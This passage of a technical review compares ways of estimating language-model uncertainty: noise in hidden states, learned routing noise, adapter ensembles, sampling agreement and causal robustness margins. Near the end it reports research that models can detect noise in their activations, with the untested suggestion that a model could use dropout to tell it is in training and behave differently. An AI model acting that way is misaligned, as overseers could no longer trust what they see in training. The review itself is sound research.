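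The comparison somewhat favours noise, because Liu and colleagues tuned α but fixed the temperature. Still, a higher temperature doesn't seem to fully substitute for noise. In a separate test on GSM8K, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 improved results further, but raising the temperature to 1.0 without noise did not. Part of the gain from noise depended on tuning α for each dataset. When they set the noise for Llama-3.2-3B once, relative to the size of its activations, the gain on GSM8K fell from 6.2 points to 3.4.

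The choice of uncertainty score can matter more than the noise. On TriviaQA, noise raised the AUROC of semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, from 75.7% to 77.2%. Predictive entropy, which is based on the probabilities of the generated tokens, reached 79.3% without noise and 79.9% with it.

Noise helped in all the layers where Liu and colleagues tried it, although the lower layers needed less. Using one noise vector for all the chosen layers worked better than drawing a new one for each, with an AUROC of 82.7% against 80.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so independent noise partly cancels. With nine noisy layers, the total noise from a shared vector has three times the standard deviation, so independent noise may have done worse because it was weaker overall.

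### Sensitivity and learned uncertainty

Adding the same vector at every token amounts to changing the biases of those layers, so each answer comes from one slightly altered network. Liu and colleagues treat these networks as samples from a rough approximation to a Bayesian posterior. They argue that the posterior should be narrow because language models train on so much data, and that small changes around the trained weights should therefore represent it reasonably well.

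But a posterior is narrow in directions where the data constrain the weights and wide where they don't, which is why its predictions vary on unfamiliar questions. Liu's noise has the same range for every hidden unit, chosen by searching for the value that best detects errors. The method doesn't estimate which changes to the network the training data would allow.

Unlike a VIB or dropout network, the model was also not trained with the noise. This puts it in the top right cell of the four-way comparison of training and test noise, so its response depends on whatever sensitivity it happened to acquire. When Liu and colleagues randomly dropped 1% of the outputs of the higher MLP layers, accuracy on CSQA fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With additive noise, it was 70.8%. Many popular language models are trained without dropout, so they have no learned noise for Monte Carlo dropout to sample.

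Sensitivity to noise can still be a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. Suppose a model scores its preferred answer 2 points above the alternative on two questions, so it is equally confident about both without noise. Noise shifts the gap with a standard deviation of 2 on the first question and 0.5 on the second. The answer then changes on 16% of runs for the first question and almost never for the second. If noise shifted every gap by the same typical amount, how often an answer changed would depend only on its original gap, which a single run without noise already provides. Noise adds information only if the model is more sensitive on the questions it gets wrong. The gains over token sampling suggest that it often is, but this doesn't make the spread of answers a measure of what the training data left undetermined.

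*Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) adds randomness to attention, which fits the network's structure more naturally. Ordinary attention outputs an average of the tokens' values, using weights that add up to one. Stochastic attention treats these weights as probabilities, samples tokens at random according to them, and averages the sampled values. The noise is therefore larger where attention is spread over tokens with different values, and absent where one token gets all the weight. A setting controls how close the result stays to the ordinary output. But this randomness also enters only at test time, and the paper applies it to scientific models, not language models.

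### Learning the noise during fine-tuning

In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) added learned noise to mixture-of-experts language models. Each layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router scores them and chooses a few for each token. Li and Wicker gave the scores a normal distribution. A small added network uses each token's hidden state to compute a full covariance matrix and a correction to the mean. The covariance matrix lets the noise raise or lower the scores of similar experts together.

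As in a VIB model, the loss adds a KL penalty to the log loss. The penalty uses a normal distribution centred on the pretrained router's scores for the same token, rather than one marginal for all inputs, so it discourages departures from those scores.

At test time, the method draws many sets of scores, averages the resulting routing probabilities and chooses the experts once. The rest of the network doesn't process the samples separately, so this version doesn't produce an implicit ensemble of predictions. A second version learns a temperature for each token and samples experts from the adjusted probabilities.

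They tested the methods on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, after fine-tuning three models. The table shows results for two of them.

| Method | Accuracy, Granite | Log loss, Granite | ECE, Granite | Accuracy, DeepSeek | Log loss, DeepSeek | ECE, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router | 74.6% | 1.38 | 25.2% | 80.2% | 1.12 | 16.8% |
| Random routing, one fixed temperature | 71.6% | 0.77 | 10.7% | 80.8% | 0.87 | 14.6% |
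| Dropout in the router | 73.4% | 0.65 | 3.7% | 79.4% | 0.73 | 10.3% |
| Learned noise on scores | 74.0% | 0.65 | 1.5% | 80.0% | 0.45 | 5.4% |
| Random routing, learned temperature | 73.6% | 0.67 | 5.2% | 79.8% | 0.43 | 6.0% |

On the third model, Qwen, learned noise cut the ECE from 12.7% to 1.4%. On Granite, it needed only about 1% more computation. On DeepSeek, it also had a much better log loss than dropout, so its advantage there didn't come only from the way ECE bins predictions.

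The fixed temperature in the table applies to the routing probabilities, not to the model's final scores. Li and Wicker did not test ordinary temperature scaling, which adjusts the final scores with one fitted constant and could have corrected much of Granite's overconfidence. With the ordinary router, Granite was right 74.6% of the time and had an ECE of 25.2%, which suggests that it assigned almost 100% confidence to nearly every answer.

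The learned noise also helped detect unfamiliar questions. Its total variance separated OpenBookQA from four other question sets with an average AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 71.7% for the variance of the scores under dropout and 65.2% for the ordinary router's entropy. The AUROC was 84.4% for medical questions and 83.4% for legal questions, but only 60.9% for an easier set of science questions. Li and Wicker tested only multiple-choice questions and did not test an ensemble.

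### Ensembles of adapters

A LoRA adapter is a low-rank addition to a model's weights. For a language model with seven billion weights, an adapter may add only a few million more, so storing several takes little memory. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) found that averaging several LoRA adapters gave better accuracy and calibration than a single fine-tuned model on six datasets.

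*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compared an adapter ensemble with separately fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The adapter ensemble had an accuracy of 92.7% and an ECE of 3.8%, and its log loss of 0.208 was lower than that of the separate copies. Bayes-LoRA, which uses a probability distribution over the adapter's weights, had a slightly lower ECE but was less accurate than a single model. For vision models, an adapter ensemble with 16 members took 1.12 times the storage space of one network.

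The ECE of 3.8% is higher than the 1.5% and 1.4% that Li and Wicker achieved with learned routing noise on Granite and Qwen, but lower than their 5.4% on DeepSeek. These figures don't show which method is better, because the models and tasks differ. A fair comparison would test an adapter ensemble and learned routing noise on the same model and questions, but neither paper includes one.

One can also combine noise with adapters. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2024) tried making the members of a memory-efficient ensemble more diverse by injecting noise during training. It then trained a separate classifier to predict hallucinations from the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. Training with this noise could be unstable in larger models, so the method needed an extra normalisation term. The noise helps create members that persist from one answer to the next, whereas Liu's noise produces a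 new altered network for each answer.

*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a single stored model gave better results than deep ensembles. The method fits a probability distribution to some of the experts' weights after training. It uses a Laplace approximation, which sets the distribution's width in each direction from the curvature of the loss, so the randomness depends on the data, unlike uniform noise. Because the randomness is in the weights, the result only indirectly supports using noise in hidden states.

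### Agreement between sampled answers

Noise in the hidden states has to improve on simpler methods that compare ordinary sampled answers. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, maths and programming. They used small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and, for some methods, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

Two methods based on agreement, Deg and EigV, had the best overall ranks. Both treat the sampled answers as points in a graph, with stronger links between more similar answers. Deg measures how strongly the answers are linked, and EigV estimates how many distinct groups they form. The table compares them with three other methods on TriviaQA, where the models answered without showing any reasoning.

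| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 69.9% | 75.7% | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| EigV | 69.9% | 75.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 69.9% | 75.3% | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 67.6% | 84.7% | 61.8% | 59.7% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 65.0% | 85.8% | 52.3% | 48.7% |

*Scores are AUROC.*

Agreement among sampled answers was the more dependable signal, but on Qwen3-4B the two methods that don't compare sampled answers did about ten points better. How well agreement works also depends on how the model answers. On GSM8K, Deg's AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was 45.7% when the model answered directly and 88.4% when it first wrote out its reasoning.

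With DeepSeek-V3, Deg reached only 57.3% on TriviaQA, possibly because a stronger model gives the same wrong answer more consistently. Hidden noise or separate models would be most valuable for detecting such errors, which token sampling can't reveal.

Ou and colleagues did not test this possibility. Their 21 experimental methods did not include Liu's noise injection, or the Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian adapters, adapter ensembles and deep ensembles covered in their survey of existing methods. The comparison therefore shows how strong the sampling baseline is, but not whether hidden noise beats it.

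Wang and colleagues tested whether hidden states without added noise contain more information than the sampled answers. They collected hidden states from ten answers and calculated their effective rank, which is close to 1 if the states all point in nearly the same direction and rises as they spread out. Averaged over four datasets, effective rank had an AUROC of 76.4%, 75.5% and 77.7% for three models, compared with 75.9%, 75.0% and 77.4% for semantic entropy. The improvement was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, which makes the gains from adding noise more interesting.

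### The smallest change that alters an answer

Pushing the hidden states in a chosen direction until the answer changes is a more controlled test of sensitivity. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method for doing this with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how a change to the hidden state in one layer affects the tokens the model will later produce.

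For each question, they used the lens to find the token that the last ten layers most often favoured just before the answer. They then pushed the hidden states in those layers towards or away from that token, in steps of 1% of the hidden state's size, up to 50%. The smallest push that changed the answer's meaning is the causal robustness margin. Finding it can take up to 100 extra answers per question, one for each of the 50 sizes in both directions.

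Across three models and five sets of questions, correct answers always had a larger average margin than wrong ones. Used alone, the margin detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 55.8% to 75.1%. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities, which needs only one answer, did better in 11 of the 15 cases.

The margin was more useful combined with other scores. Adding it to self-consistency, the level of agreement among ten sampled answers, raised the AUROC in all 15 cases, by 5.3 points on average. Adding it to token entropy helped in most cases but slightly reduced the AUROC on medical questions for all three models. So the margin contains information that self-consistency does not, though token entropy from a single run often provides some of it already.

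Komanduri and colleagues also tested whether the margin grows when a model learns more, as it should if a small margin reflects missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on facts about some people, places and other subjects, but not on facts about a control group of subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, taught subjects | Margin, taught subjects | Margin, control subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1% → 55.4% | 0.042 → 0.060 | 0.043 → 0.037 |
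| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% → 32.8% | 0.031 → 0.049 | 0.030 → 0.046 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.1% → 43.0% | 0.012 → 0.019 | 0.015 → 0.013 |

For Llama and Gemma, the margin grew only for the subjects in the training material. For Qwen, it grew almost as much for the control subjects, so fine-tuning must also have affected Qwen in a way unrelated to the new facts. These results are better evidence of a link to epistemic uncertainty than error detection alone, because they involve a change in what the models had learned. But the method uses directed pushes, and the effects of random noise might not change with new knowledge in the same way.

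### Whether models react to the noise itself

Using noise as a probe assumes that it disturbs the processing of a question without otherwise changing what the model does. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can detect such disturbances. The researchers gave eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, a prompt containing two sentences. They applied dropout or Gaussian noise to the hidden activations for one sentence and asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

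The models could also detect noise without a second sentence for comparison. When asked whether there had been a disturbance, none answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time if there had been none. At the highest strengths in the main tests, most answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and 96% for normal noise. The models still answered simple questions about the sentences with at least 95% accuracy at those strengths, so the noise had not made the text unreadable.

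Telling the two kinds of noise apart was harder. Without any examples, two Qwen models got better at it as the noise got stronger, and most of the other models could learn the difference from labelled examples in the prompt. According to the models' technical reports, none had been trained with either kind of noise. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a model might use dropout to tell that it is in training and behave differently then, but they did not test this.

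These results don't invalidate Liu's method. The models were answering direct questions about the disturbance, and it isn't known whether detecting noise changes their answers to ordinary questions. Even if it does, an equally strong reaction on every question might not change how the questions rank by uncertainty. Noise would be more of a problem if it made a model hedge or change its answer mainly on certain topics, because the spread would then partly measure the model's reaction to the noise. Repeating Liu's experiment with noise too weak for the model to detect would help check this. If the gain over token sampling remained, detection couldn't explain it.

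*From Noise to Diversity* gives more direct evidence that random inputs can change a model's behaviour. It added untrained random vectors to the prompt, before or after the question. Putting them before the question raised one small maths model's accuracy on GSM8K from 37.5% to 66.1% when the prompt used a chat format the model had not been trained on. The same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 85.8% to 76.3%. Noise in the prompt is different from noise in the upper layers, but such large effects show why an experiment should report accuracy with and without noise, as Liu's does.

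### The missing comparison with separate models

None of these studies compares adding noise to a language model's hidden states with using an ensemble of separately pretrained models. Adapter ensembles can't stand in for that comparison because their members share the same pretrained weights, so they may all repeat any error learned in pretraining. Hidden-state noise that performed as well as an adapter ensemble could therefore replace separate fine-tuning, but it might still do worse than separately pretrained models.

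Researchers could make the comparison with small language models by pretraining several on the same text from different random starting weights. They could then compare token sampling, Liu's noise, noise learned during fine-tuning, adapter ensembles and the separate models, drawing the same number of answers from each. Log loss on multiple-choice questions, measured after temperature scaling, would give each method a deep ensemble equivalent. The most informative questions would be those to which one model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If the separately pretrained models disagreed on these questions but noisy runs of one model did not, the noise would miss the errors that an ensemble is most needed to catch.
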